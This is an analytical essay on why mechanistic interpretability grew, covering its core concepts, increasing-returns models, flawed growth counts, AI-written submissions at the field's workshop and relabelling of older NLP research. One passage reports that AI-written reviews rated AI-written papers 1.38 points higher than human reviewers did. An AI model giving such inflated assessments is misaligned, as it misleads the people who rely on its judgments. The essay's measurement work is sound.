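# Why mechanistic interpretability grew: explanations other than increasing returns

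## What is mechanistic interpretability, and why does its growth need explaining?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it, and the name also covers the community that does this work. Developers don't write a neural network line by line. They choose a training procedure, run it on a great many examples, and end up with a working program without knowing how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes developers as specifying how models learn but not what they learn. In 2023, on AXRP, a podcast about research on the risks of AI, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, compared mechanistic interpretability to trying to turn a compiled program's machine instructions back into source code that a person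 can read.

Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability must study a model's internals and support causal claims. In practice, this means intervening on the model, for example by deleting a component or overwriting its output, and seeing what changes. Suppose a researcher can tell from a model's internal state whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. That is a correlation. If she then edits that state and the verb changes from "are" to "is", she has evidence about mechanism. Many people use the term more loosely, so estimates of the field's size depend heavily on the definition.

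### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A network's weights are numbers set during training. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they vary with the input. Anyone who has a model's files can print out every weight and activation, but can't tell what the numbers mean just by looking at them.

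Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something, such as the text being in French or a patch of an image containing a curve. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the basic units of a network's representations, which "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors", though they concede that the notion is elusive. A neuron, which is a single unit of the network, often doesn't stand for just one feature. The same neuron may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations of neurons. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy version in which a network has to pass five features through a layer with only two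 dimensions, and the rarer each feature is, the more of them the layer holds. The field's best-known tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once.

A circuit is a group of components, joined by weights, that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard example involves a component called the induction head. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. Suppose the text is "Mrs Okafor opened the door. Then Mrs", and each word is one token. A head in an early layer passes information one step to the right, so that the activations at "Okafor" record that the previous word was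 "Mrs". The induction head sits in a later layer. At the final "Mrs", it compares that word with the record at every earlier position, finds a match at "Okafor", and raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token. Together, the two heads find an earlier place where the current word occurred and predict whatever came after it. This works on almost any repeated sequence, not only names.

Nanda told AXRP that he and his colleagues found this circuit in two-layer models with only attention heads. They then found it in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters (weights). Results like this make the field look cumulative, because a circuit that a few people had worked out in a toy model also existed in much larger ones, and later researchers could start from it.

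The research programme behind all this began with image models. From 2017 Chris Olah and his collaborators published studies in the online journal *Distill* arguing that vision networks contain features people can recognise, and their Circuits articles of 2020 described how weights combine those features into algorithms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, moved to language models with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and its paper on induction heads followed in 2022. (Researchers in natural language processing had studied the insides of language models since about 2016, under other names.)

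The field then grew quickly. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described it as "exploding" from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. In 2026, one workshop received 801 submissions.

### What increasing returns would mean

Some people read this growth as a sign that the field became more productive as it became larger. Economists call that increasing returns, and for a research field the usual way to write it is

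Y = A × N^b

where Y is the field's output in a year (papers, for example), N is field size, meaning the number of people working in it, and A is a constant for how productive researchers are for reasons unrelated to field size. The exponent b carries the claim. If b is 1, output rises in step with people. Above 1, each added researcher raises output by more than the one before, and below 1 by less.

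Suppose ten researchers write ten papers a year and the field grows to a hundred people.

| Value of b | Papers from 10 researchers | Papers from 100 researchers | Papers per researcher at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 63 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 158 | 1.58 |

When b is 1.2, ten times as many researchers produce about 16 times as many papers. The eleventh researcher adds roughly 1.2 papers a year and the hundred-and-first adds about 1.9. When b is 1, each adds one paper a year.

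People who say a field is "taking off" tend to conflate three things: more people, more output, and more output per person. The table's middle row shows a tenfold increase in people and papers with no change in output per person. Some real fields have grown even as output per person fell. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) fitted a close relative of the formula to six young fields, relating each year's new papers to that year's new authors. For research on H5N1 bird flu the exponent was 0.87, so papers per new author fell as more authors arrived. The number of authors was still climbing fast, with no sign of levelling off, because outbreaks had made the subject urgent. The exponent for prion research, which public alarm over mad cow disease had helped to enlarge, was 0.78.

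Their other four fields had exponents above 1, from 1.13 for cosmic strings to 1.37 for quantum computing. Those figures don't prove that researchers were helping one another along, because A can change too. Suppose b is exactly 1 and a field starts with ten researchers and ten papers. If some outside event, such as a new instrument or a flood of grants, makes every researcher 58% more productive while the field grows to a hundred researchers, it ends up with 158 papers, the same as it would with a constant A and b at 1.2. Counts of people and papers at two dates can't distinguish these cases. Bettencourt and colleagues recognized this. In quantum computing the exponent was 1.00 until about 1994 and jumped to 1.37 after new algorithms and experiments appeared, and they suggested that the high values for quantum computing and carbon nanotubes might reflect intense funding and media attention.

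Comparisons between fields of different sizes give lower figures. Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, compared hundreds of subfields of physics and mathematics and 129 of economics, and found exponents of 1.04, 1.07 and 1.01 respectively. At these rates, a subfield with ten times the authors would have about 10 to 12 times the papers. Even this small gain is doubtful, because all three exponents dropped below 1 when they counted every appearance of a name on a paper instead of counting each person once. Papers in larger subfields have more authors, so the number of papers per person can rise through co-authorship without anyone getting more done.

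### The case at its strongest

Increasing returns are still plausible in a very young and very small field, and the argument for them there is good.

Neglected fields are hard to enter. The animal-welfare researcher who posts as saulius (2020) made this point in *A cause can be too neglected*, drawing on problems that almost nobody works on, such as the treatment of fish that anglers use as bait. The first people to work on such a problem have no earlier work to build on, no mentors and no organisation to join, and they have to persuade supporters who have never heard of the subject. Those who come later inherit whatever the first arrivals put in place. Mechanistic interpretability fits this description. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves said that its most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists, and they wrote their review partly to fix that. Nanda spent a period as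 an independent researcher producing resources to help build the field. Barez and colleagues published code notebooks that reproduce the main findings of the methods they survey.

Such work takes a fixed amount of effort, and its benefit grows with the audience. If a tutorial takes its author 200 hours and saves each reader 40, the field loses 80 hours with three readers and gains 3,800 with a hundred. Software works the same way, and a larger field can employ someone just to maintain it. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours has made the equivalent point about small charities, where the fifth employee can easily matter more than the fourth because of specialisation and fixed costs.

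Shared concepts also save time. A newcomer who has heard of superposition won't spend months working out why one neuron responds to both cats and cars. Venues bring together people who can judge the work and find collaborators. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, traced co-authorship in eight fields and found that each began as small, disconnected groups and went through an abrupt change in structure as it matured. A related analysis, *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), found that co-authorship links grew faster than the number of authors in virtually every field, with exponents between 1.05 and 1.38. The exception was cold fusion, with an exponent of about 1. More links don't necessarily mean more results, but they are how one researcher could make another more productive.

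Donny Feng adds on the Effective Altruism Forum that wider adoption can make earlier investments more valuable, as it did for the internet. A method for finding features becomes more useful when a hundred other people use it, report where it fails and publish comparable results.

In a fair version of the argument, increasing returns eventually end. Once everybody has the tutorials and the software, spreading the work of making them over yet more people gains very little, and newcomers start to duplicate one another. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom saulius quotes, describes the path as an S-curve, with returns that rise at first and diminish later. A single exponent cannot describe such a curve, so b might be well above 1 when a field has thirty people and below 1 once it has a thousand.

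The argument also has a gap, because the formula takes N as given. To explain why the field grew, it needs a further step in which higher productivity attracts more people and money, who raise productivity again. Bettencourt and colleagues note that in economic models of this kind, decreasing returns always stop growth at some finite size, while increasing returns may let it continue indefinitely. But a larger field can also attract more people without any gain in productivity, because students go where the supervisors are. Bettencourt and colleagues' own model of recruitment, borrowed from epidemiology, works this way. Researchers pick up a topic from people who already work on it, spend some years in apprenticeship, and pass it on. The model reproduces the author counts of all six fields without including output per person.

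### Why funders care

The people who argue in these terms are mostly in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its standard advice has been to prefer neglected problems, because it assumes diminishing returns, where the first million dollars does more than the hundredth. That advice can mislead if returns rise at the start. As a commenter on saulius's post pointed out, a small grant to a tiny field may all go to set-up costs, while a large one might get the field past them.

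Funders mostly want to know whether money can tip a small field into take-off. The direct gain from increasing returns is fairly modest. At a b of 1.2, a grant that doubles a field from ten people to twenty multiplies its output by 2.3 instead of 2, which wouldn't change many decisions. The gain would be much larger if the field kept growing after the grant ran out. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied this for ten fields that aim to develop a technology, among them fusion power and quantum computing. They called a field self-sustaining when it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. Eight of the ten became self-sustaining, after 5 to 63 years, with a median of 18. Funding from sources willing to accept failure, above a threshold of $1 million a year in 1990 dollars, tended to appear in the twenty years beforehand. Snodin says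 that their data cannot establish causation, and that such funding is close to being part of what "self-sustaining" means. They judged quantum computing not yet self-sustaining in 1993 but self-sustaining by 1996. Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers, was discovered in between and seems to have tipped the field.

The history of mechanistic interpretability is tempting evidence for a funder because a small field recently grew large after early philanthropic interest. A foundation could hope to repeat that growth in another small field if increasing returns drove it, but if the growth came from outside, the same money spent elsewhere would buy little more than the work it paid for. In the same conversation, MacAskill gave both kinds of reason for favouring work on AI over causes he thought might be equally important, saying that his community had already paid the start-up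 costs and that it was "boom time in AI".

The other explanations do not require one researcher to make another more productive, and several could be true at once. Part of the growth may be only apparent, because established researchers adopted a new name for work they already did. The boom in large language models may have enlarged every subject connected with them. Philanthropies and AI laboratories may have paid for the jobs. Open weights, the published parameters of trained models that anyone can download and inspect, may have let in people who had no access to a laboratory's own systems. Students and academics may have chosen the subject because it was good for their careers. It may also have spread because it is legible, meaning that outsiders such as funders and reviewers can easily see what the work is and whether it succeeded.

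## How much has the field grown, and how good are the counts?

Nobody takes a yearly census of mechanistic interpretability, so claims about its growth rest on a few partial series and insiders' impressions. The figure of 801 submissions comes from the field's own workshop, a one-day meeting held alongside ICML or NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. *An Analysis of AI-Generated Content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the workshop's programme chairs, gives the totals for all three editions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports database searches for published papers. An inventory of AI safety organisations, which its compiler drew up in 2022 and rebuilt in 2025, estimates staff in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on a subject count as one. The insiders'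 impressions include the "handful" that became "hundreds" in Wiblin's introduction to his interview with Nanda.

| Series | Figures | What it counts | What it misses or wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop submissions | 143 (2024), 320 (2025), 801 (2026) | Papers sent to the workshop, accepted or not | Misses work that authors sent elsewhere or only posted online; includes incoherent and AI-written papers |
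| Web of Science hits for "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 (2022), 9 (2023), 23 (2024) | Publications in the database that match the phrase | Misses forum posts, most workshop papers and authors who use other terms |
| Staff in technical AI safety | about 300 (2022), about 600 (2025) | Full-time equivalents at organisations known for safety work | Misses researchers elsewhere; most of those it includes don't work on interpretability |
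| The same inventory's interpretability category | 122 (2025) | Full-time equivalents at ten organisations | Misses Google DeepMind's team and many university researchers |
| Insiders' impressions | a "handful" (about 2020), "hundreds" (2025) | People an insider thinks of as being in the field | No stated method |

Annual growth rates differ widely by measure. Staff in technical AI safety grew by about 26% a year, while workshop submissions grew about 2.4-fold and database hits nearly tripled. Impressions that the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds imply that it doubled each year, if a handful means five and hundreds means two hundred.

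### Counting people

In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that the field had fairly recently grown to "a couple of hundred people". *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the workshop's next edition, reports that the workshop received 320 submissions in August 2025 and drew more than 600 attendees that December. These figures are compatible, since Nanda was presumably thinking of people whose main work is interpretability, while the workshop also attracts students trying a first project, researchers from neighbouring subjects and the merely curious. Its full authors can include people who spend only one month of the year on an interpretability paper, which is a twelfth of a full-time equivalent.

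The inventory is a crude attempt to measure working time. Its compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and called the resulting number an intuitive guess. Each organisation goes into a single category, so Anthropic's 40 safety researchers all count as interpretability and Google DeepMind's 30 all count as miscellaneous. Nanda's team at DeepMind therefore adds nothing to the interpretability total. Of the 122 people counted under interpretability, 84 work at Anthropic, Goodfire or Transluce. A reader who works at a university safety centre objected that the inventory measures employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and leaves out academics who do similar work under another label.

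Its growth figures are less reliable than its totals. The doubling from 300 to 600 compares an old list with a longer new one. Organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 account for about 400 people, which would make the growth 1.5 times. That growth estimate is too low, because the new version counts each organisation's present staff as if they had all been there since it opened. It therefore lists 40 interpretability researchers at Anthropic in 2021, the company's first year. The compiler accepted this criticism when another reader recalled at most 30 people in the whole of AI safety in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model. A third reader noticed that each revision had raised the historical figures, and suggested that the current total might also be 50% to 100% too low.

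Combining this series with the workshop's would be a mistake. The compiler fitted growth of 21% a year to technical safety staff, or about 1.45 times as many people over the 23 months between the workshop's first and third deadlines. Submissions grew by a factor of 5.6 over the same period. Dividing one by the other would suggest that output per person had nearly quadrupled, but most of that increase would come from counting papers by people whom the inventory leaves out.

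### Searching for the name

Database searches have the opposite weakness, because they miss most of the papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications for 2024 in Web of Science, a large index of scholarly literature. In June of that year, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) alone accepted 93 papers. The workshop is "non-archival", meaning its papers don't count as formally published and can still be submitted to a journal or conference. Much of the field's other early work appeared on blogs and forums, which such databases don't index.

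Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two problems with searching for the field by name. One is exclusion, where the search misses papers that belong to the field but don't use its name, often because the researchers haven't heard of it. The other is broadness, where the search returns papers that use similar words about something else. Biologists, physicists and engineers have long offered mechanistic explanations, and most of the hits in PubMed, the medical database, concerned medicine. One combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain tumour. Narrowing the search to remove such papers also removes papers that belong to the field.

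With so few papers, small changes in the search wording change the counts a lot. When they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning", they found one paper for 2022, two for 2023 and five for 2024. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned three, nine and 23, a 7.7-fold increase in two years, but one more paper in 2022 would have reduced that to less than sixfold. A search for the same phrase on 17 April 2025 returned only 24 papers in total, but their yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35, and they don't explain the difference.

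The direction of the trend is probably right. In the same database, publications on "explainable artificial intelligence", a much larger subject that includes interpretability, rose from 934 to 1,963 over the same two years, or 2.1 times. General expansion of the database therefore can't account for the whole rise in mechanistic interpretability. The size of that rise is less certain, because relabelled work would also add to it.

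### What the workshop series measures

The workshop gives the best series available because it has kept one name and much the same subject for three editions. Its submissions seem to be growing faster. They rose by a factor of 2.2 in the 15 months between the 2024 and 2025 deadlines, a doubling about every 13 months. By the next deadline, less than nine months later, they had risen by another factor of 2.5, a doubling about every six and a half months.

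The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had a broad scope from the beginning, so a widening of its subject can't explain much of the growth. Its *Reminder* (2025) advertised an "Expanded Scope" that took in replications, critiques, software, datasets, teaching materials and position pieces. But the first edition's call for papers had already invited open-source tools, datasets, coding tutorials and position pieces, as well as negative results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, an announcement on the Alignment Forum, also welcomed anything that helped explain a model's internals "even if it's not 'traditional' mech interp". This breadth does mean that the series covers more than the strict definition of the field. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) accepted any paper that advances the use of a network's internal states to understand it. A purely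 correlational study could meet that test but would fail the requirement of Barez and colleagues that the work support causal claims.

The rules about previous publication did loosen. In 2024 the organisers accepted papers under review elsewhere but not those already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal. Two years later the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited papers already accepted to the main ICML conference. Some of the 801 may therefore be papers the 2024 rules would have excluded, though the chairs don't report how many. In every edition, authors with a manuscript under review at a large conference could also send it to the workshop with almost no extra work. The counts also treat four-page and nine-page papers the same.

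The first count may also understate the size of the field. A new workshop attracts fewer papers than an established one in a field of the same size, because some researchers haven't heard of it and others wait to see whether it is any good. The Alignment Forum announcement called the 2024 workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy, which suggests that many researchers already worked on mechanistic interpretability when the organisers received their first 143 papers. If so, part of the later rise would be existing researchers starting to submit.

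Counting accepted papers instead wouldn't solve these problems. The 2026 venue had room for roughly 200 posters, and the chairs added a category of virtual posters to avoid rejecting good papers for lack of space. The number of acceptances depends on such decisions as well as on the quality of submissions.

### Papers written by AI

The strongest doubts about the 801 submissions come from the people who had to read them. Arditi and colleagues, who are specialists, went through hundreds of abstracts for the 2026 edition and often could not work out what one claimed after reading it three times. Reviewers complained about spending time on low-effort AI-generated papers. The chairs then ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text.

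The method follows one that NeurIPS (2026) used for its position papers. The program splits a paper into chunks, by default 250 to 350 words long, and estimates the probability that each one is AI-generated. It flags chunks above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of chunks flagged. The score measures style, so it can't show whether an AI system designed the experiments or wrote the code. A researcher who did all the science herself but let a model write the paper would get a high score.

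They found more AI-written text in each edition. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. Scores for AI-written text rose steadily across the tiers from spotlight to rejected papers. Papers that read as heavily AI-written were accepted much less often than those that read as human.

The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share whose first author was also first author on another submission to the same edition rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both groups contained more AI-written text than the average submission.

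The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review. They ran two automatic screens, one for abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated and one for references to papers that don't exist. A chair then read every paper that either screen caught and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were egregious. Fluent AI-written papers with real references went on to the reviewers, so 59 is not a count of AI-written papers.

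The reviewers weren't a reliable filter either. Almost every review in 2024 read as human-written. By 2026, half of reviews had at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17% were flagged throughout. AI-written reviews gave heavily AI-written papers an average recommendation of 3.82, against 3.08 from human reviewers. That gap could reflect differences in the papers each kind of reviewer received, so the chairs looked at 24 AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. On those, the AI-written reviews scored 1.38 points higher. Some weak papers were probably accepted as a result, which is one more reason to distrust acceptance counts.

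The detector seems to raise few false alarms. When NeurIPS tested it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT existed, none had half or more of its text flagged. It also passed human writing that a model had only proofread or lightly edited, though that test used just ten passages. The proportions are less reliable because they depend on chunk size. With the default size, 42.7% of the position papers scored 90% or more, but with chunks of about 100 words only 12.7% did. Text extraction can also introduce errors. Pangram, the company behind the detector, studied papers for another conference and found that a standard PDF reader often mishandled line numbers, images and tables. The workshop's chairs used the same reader but added their own clean-up code. Comparisons between groups or years scored the same way are safer than any single percentage.

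The surge in AI writing also extends well beyond one field. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share of papers with at least half their text flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. In a comment on the chairs' analysis, someone involved in running the journal TMLR reported that its single-author papers had increased 13-fold in a year and that it now limits authors who write only solo papers to two submissions a year.

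Arditi and colleagues mention several causes of the workshop's growth: the expansion of AI research generally, the newness of their subfield, and AI tools that make manuscripts easier to produce. They say they don't attempt to "disentangle" them, which is reasonable because three yearly totals aren't enough to separate causes that all rose together. But their figures allow a rough estimate of how much one of these causes might matter.

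### A rough correction

Solo papers are where one would most expect to find people who gave a research prompt to an AI agent and submitted the result. They rose from about 13 of 143 submissions (9%) to about 192 of 801 (24%). Without them, submissions grow from about 130 to 609, a factor of 4.7 instead of 5.6. Solo papers account for about 179 of the 658 extra submissions, or 27%. The growth factor is also 4.7 if solo papers are assumed to have stayed at 9% of the total, so the correction requires only that the increase in their share was spurious, not that every solo paper was worthless.

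| Papers removed | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 143 | 801 | 5.6 times |
| The 59 that the chairs rejected before review in 2026 | 143 | 742 | 5.2 times |
| All solo-authored papers | 130 | 609 | 4.7 times |
| Solo-authored papers and all papers by repeat first authors, if no paper is both | 122 | 457 | 3.8 times |

Some papers surely belong to both groups, so the last row subtracts them twice and overstates the correction. It also excludes all work by any student who led two good projects.

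The growth rate of 4.7 may be too low, because many solo papers are genuine and the correction may remove too many of them. People outside universities and laboratories often have nobody to write with, and a field that is good at attracting beginners should have more people in that position. AI tools may also let one competent person finish a project that used to take two. That would be a real gain in output, but it would come from the tools and not from the size of the field.

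The correction may also take out too little. Adding one friend's name moves a paper out of the solo category, and the chairs found AI-written text well beyond the solo papers. Now that writing and coding take less work, honest teams also produce more, and they can submit a half-finished side project that they would have abandoned in 2024. The correction also doesn't account for the looser rule on papers already accepted elsewhere, or for researchers who were already working in 2024 but hadn't yet heard of the workshop.

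The second set of reasons seems stronger, because AI tools help teams as well as solo authors, and the correction adjusts only the solo papers. Without these tools and the looser rules, the field would probably have grown less than 4.7-fold.

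## How much of the growth is older research under a new name?

Even the 4.7-fold estimate counts every paper as additional research on the insides of neural networks, but some of those papers probably came from people who already did such research under another name. If a linguist trained classifiers on a model's activations in 2018 and now does much the same work as mechanistic interpretability, the field gains a researcher without any increase in the total amount of research.

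### Two communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups came to do similar work on language models while knowing little about each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published on interpretability in natural language processing (NLP) by 2019, so the account comes from the older of the two groups.

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. They mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and asked, for example, whether such a network could make a verb agree with a subject several words back. Interest surged when transformers replaced recurrent networks as the standard design. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, soon topped the rankings on standard language tasks, and researchers wanted to know how it did so. They found that its lower layers captured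 local features of a sentence and that some attention heads followed grammatical relations. This work became known as BERTology, and a survey of it had appeared by 2020.

Many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience, but they soon found one. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpretability, first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability and analysis.

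The name "mechanistic interpretability" came from computer vision. Interpretability there mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's answer, and many researchers had come to distrust them. Olah has said that a senior colleague at Google Brain dismissed all interpretability as worthless because of saliency maps, and that he chose the term to make such sceptics look again. His work on circuits departed from earlier interpretability research in vision, but when his group took up language in 2021, it continued work that others had started five years earlier.

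The people who followed him into language models mostly came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. Many feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know that this community existed, and the newcomers may have assumed that NLP researchers stayed off the forums because they weren't interested. Popular guides for beginners started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, which made the earlier literature easy to miss.

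This history makes paper counts hard to interpret, because part of the growth recorded in databases came when the newcomers, who had already been publishing elsewhere, began submitting to academic conferences.

### Four meanings of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic", two that describe the research and two that describe who does it. The table applies each use to four imaginary pieces of work.

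| Meaning | NLP researchers train a classifier on activations | NLP researchers alter activations and watch the output | A safety-forum post describes features without testing them | A medical team ranks which input words mattered, without looking inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside the model | No | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical: describes a model's internals in any way | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
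| Narrow cultural: comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | No | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural: any interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow technical meaning is close to Barez and colleagues' requirement that research on internals support causal claims. The narrow cultural meaning excludes that same experiment but includes an untested forum post. Nanda came close to the cultural meaning in his 2022 guide to the field, where he wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from other interpretability because of its culture and research taste. A count of the field can therefore rise simply because people switch from a narrow meaning to a broad one.

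### Who did what first

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular, from a model's activations. NLP researchers were using probes by 2016 and soon found that badly designed ones appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, which suggested that the probes themselves were learning the property. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing each probe with a control. A later technique, amnesic probing, removes the property from the activations to test whether the model's predictions change.

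Researchers in the newer community also took up probes and met the same objections. One of their favourite tools, the logit lens, came from a 2020 LessWrong post and turns a middle layer's activations into a guess at the next word. Saphra and Wiegreffe place it in the same line as earlier probes that followed the model's own processing, and note that critics have faulted both for giving an incomplete causal explanation.

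Activation patching has a similar history. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and sees whether the output changes. To study gender bias, she might copy an activation from "The man said that" into "The nurse said that" and check whether the model becomes less likely to continue with "she". In his guide, Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper on editing the facts stored in a GPT model. But two teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Jesse Vig's team used it to study gender bias, and Atticus Geiger's used it to study how models handle negation. Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic but classed the 2022 paper as not mechanistic, a distinction that is hard to justify on technical grounds.

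Sparse autoencoders also had a precedent. In 2018, a method called SPINE used one to turn word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words, into longer lists in which most entries are zero and the rest are easier for a person to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic applied the idea to a transformer's activations, and many papers followed.

The newer community did find new things. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. But by 2023 some NLP researchers were publicly complaining that the newer community was rediscovering earlier results. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year to reinvent probing again, and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work.

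Rediscovery also weakens the case for increasing returns. In the formula Y = A × N^b, a paper that repeats a 2019 result adds as much to Y as one with a new result. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the split between the communities leads to duplicated effort, so a larger field may have produced more papers per person without learning more per person. They don't estimate how much effort was duplicated.

### Why the older community took up the name

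Many NLP researchers then began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe think they did so to show they were part of a conversation whose energy and resources they couldn't ignore. Students and funders also liked the name. Because much of the growth in interpretability was happening under that name, it no longer distinguished the two communities.

This account is plausible, and social-media posts by people on both sides support it, but we can't tell from it how many researchers renamed their work or how many papers they wrote afterwards.

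### Counting by method

Sorting papers by method avoids part of the problem, because a patching experiment is classified the same way whatever its authors called it. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, sorted a decade of research this way. They searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for papers on interpreting language models and kept the 14,676 with at least one NLP keyword and one interpretability keyword in the title or abstract. They then used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify each paper's relevance and type of method from its title and abstract, taking the majority of three answers. This left 2,009 papers, 1,495 from NLP and computer science and 514 from other fields such as medicine and neuroscience.

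To check the results, one author labelled 100 randomly chosen papers by hand. The model had assigned the same kind of method in 92% of cases, and 96% of the papers it had classified as relevant were relevant. This supports the overall results, but 100 random papers would include only about nine mechanistic ones, too few to show how well the model identified that category.

In Calderon and Reichart's summary, mechanistic interpretability and probing each account for about 12% of the NLP papers. The full table has 167 mechanistic papers, or 11.2%, and 168 on probing. Only nine mechanistic papers came from outside NLP and computer science. Calderon and Reichart say that each method's share within NLP was generally stable over the decade, until large language models changed the pattern. Feature attribution, which scores how much each input word mattered, was less stable than this suggests, since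 its share fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. Growth in explanations written by the models themselves offset much of the fall.

For the last two years of data, June 2022 to June 2024, they also compared papers that mention a large language model in the abstract with papers that don't. Mechanistic methods made up 15.2% of the first group and 10.6% of the second. The published percentages fit counts of 60 out of 396 papers and 37 out of 350. With numbers that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 6% of the time.

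These figures also allow a rough comparison over time. The two groups together contain 97 mechanistic papers out of 746, or 13.0%. Calderon and Reichart excluded papers whose method the model had marked as unknown, including 64 in NLP, which leaves 685 papers from before June 2022. The other 70 mechanistic papers make up 10.2% of those. Mechanistic research grew a lot, but mostly because interpretability as a whole was growing. Its share rose by only about 27%, from 10.2% to 13.0%.

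Counting papers by name suggests much faster growth than counting them by method. Between 2022 and 2024, Web of Science counts rose 7.7-fold for "mechanistic interpretability" and 2.1-fold for explainable AI, so by name the subject outgrew its parent field by a factor of 3.6. By method, its share of the parent field rose from 10.2% to 13.0%, a factor of about 1.3, over a longer period. The ratio between these two factors means little, because the databases and parent fields differ and the Web of Science count for the phrase starts from only three papers. Still, much of the apparent surge up to 2024 was probably a change of name or venue, since few of the 70 earlier papers can have used a name that Olah introduced in 2020 and that hardly appears in the database before 2023.

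The method-based count still depends partly on the label. The model chose from a list of categories that included mechanistic interpretability, and it probably put abstracts that used the phrase in that category whatever their method. The search presumably excluded forum posts, so the count also misses most of the newer community's early work. Both errors would exaggerate the rise in the mechanistic share.

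Counting probing as mechanistic makes an even larger difference, doubling the NLP total from 167 to 335 with no new research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method even though it is older than the field. Barez and colleagues devote a subchapter to probing. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) lists probing and mechanistic interpretability as separate lines of research. Comparing an old count with a new one therefore requires checking how each classified probing papers.

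### How large the older field was

Relabelling can explain much of the growth only if enough people were already doing similar research. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, collected papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a rise of 78% and the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020. They found 477 such papers over the whole period, making interpretability and analysis the sixth-largest of 27 subject areas.

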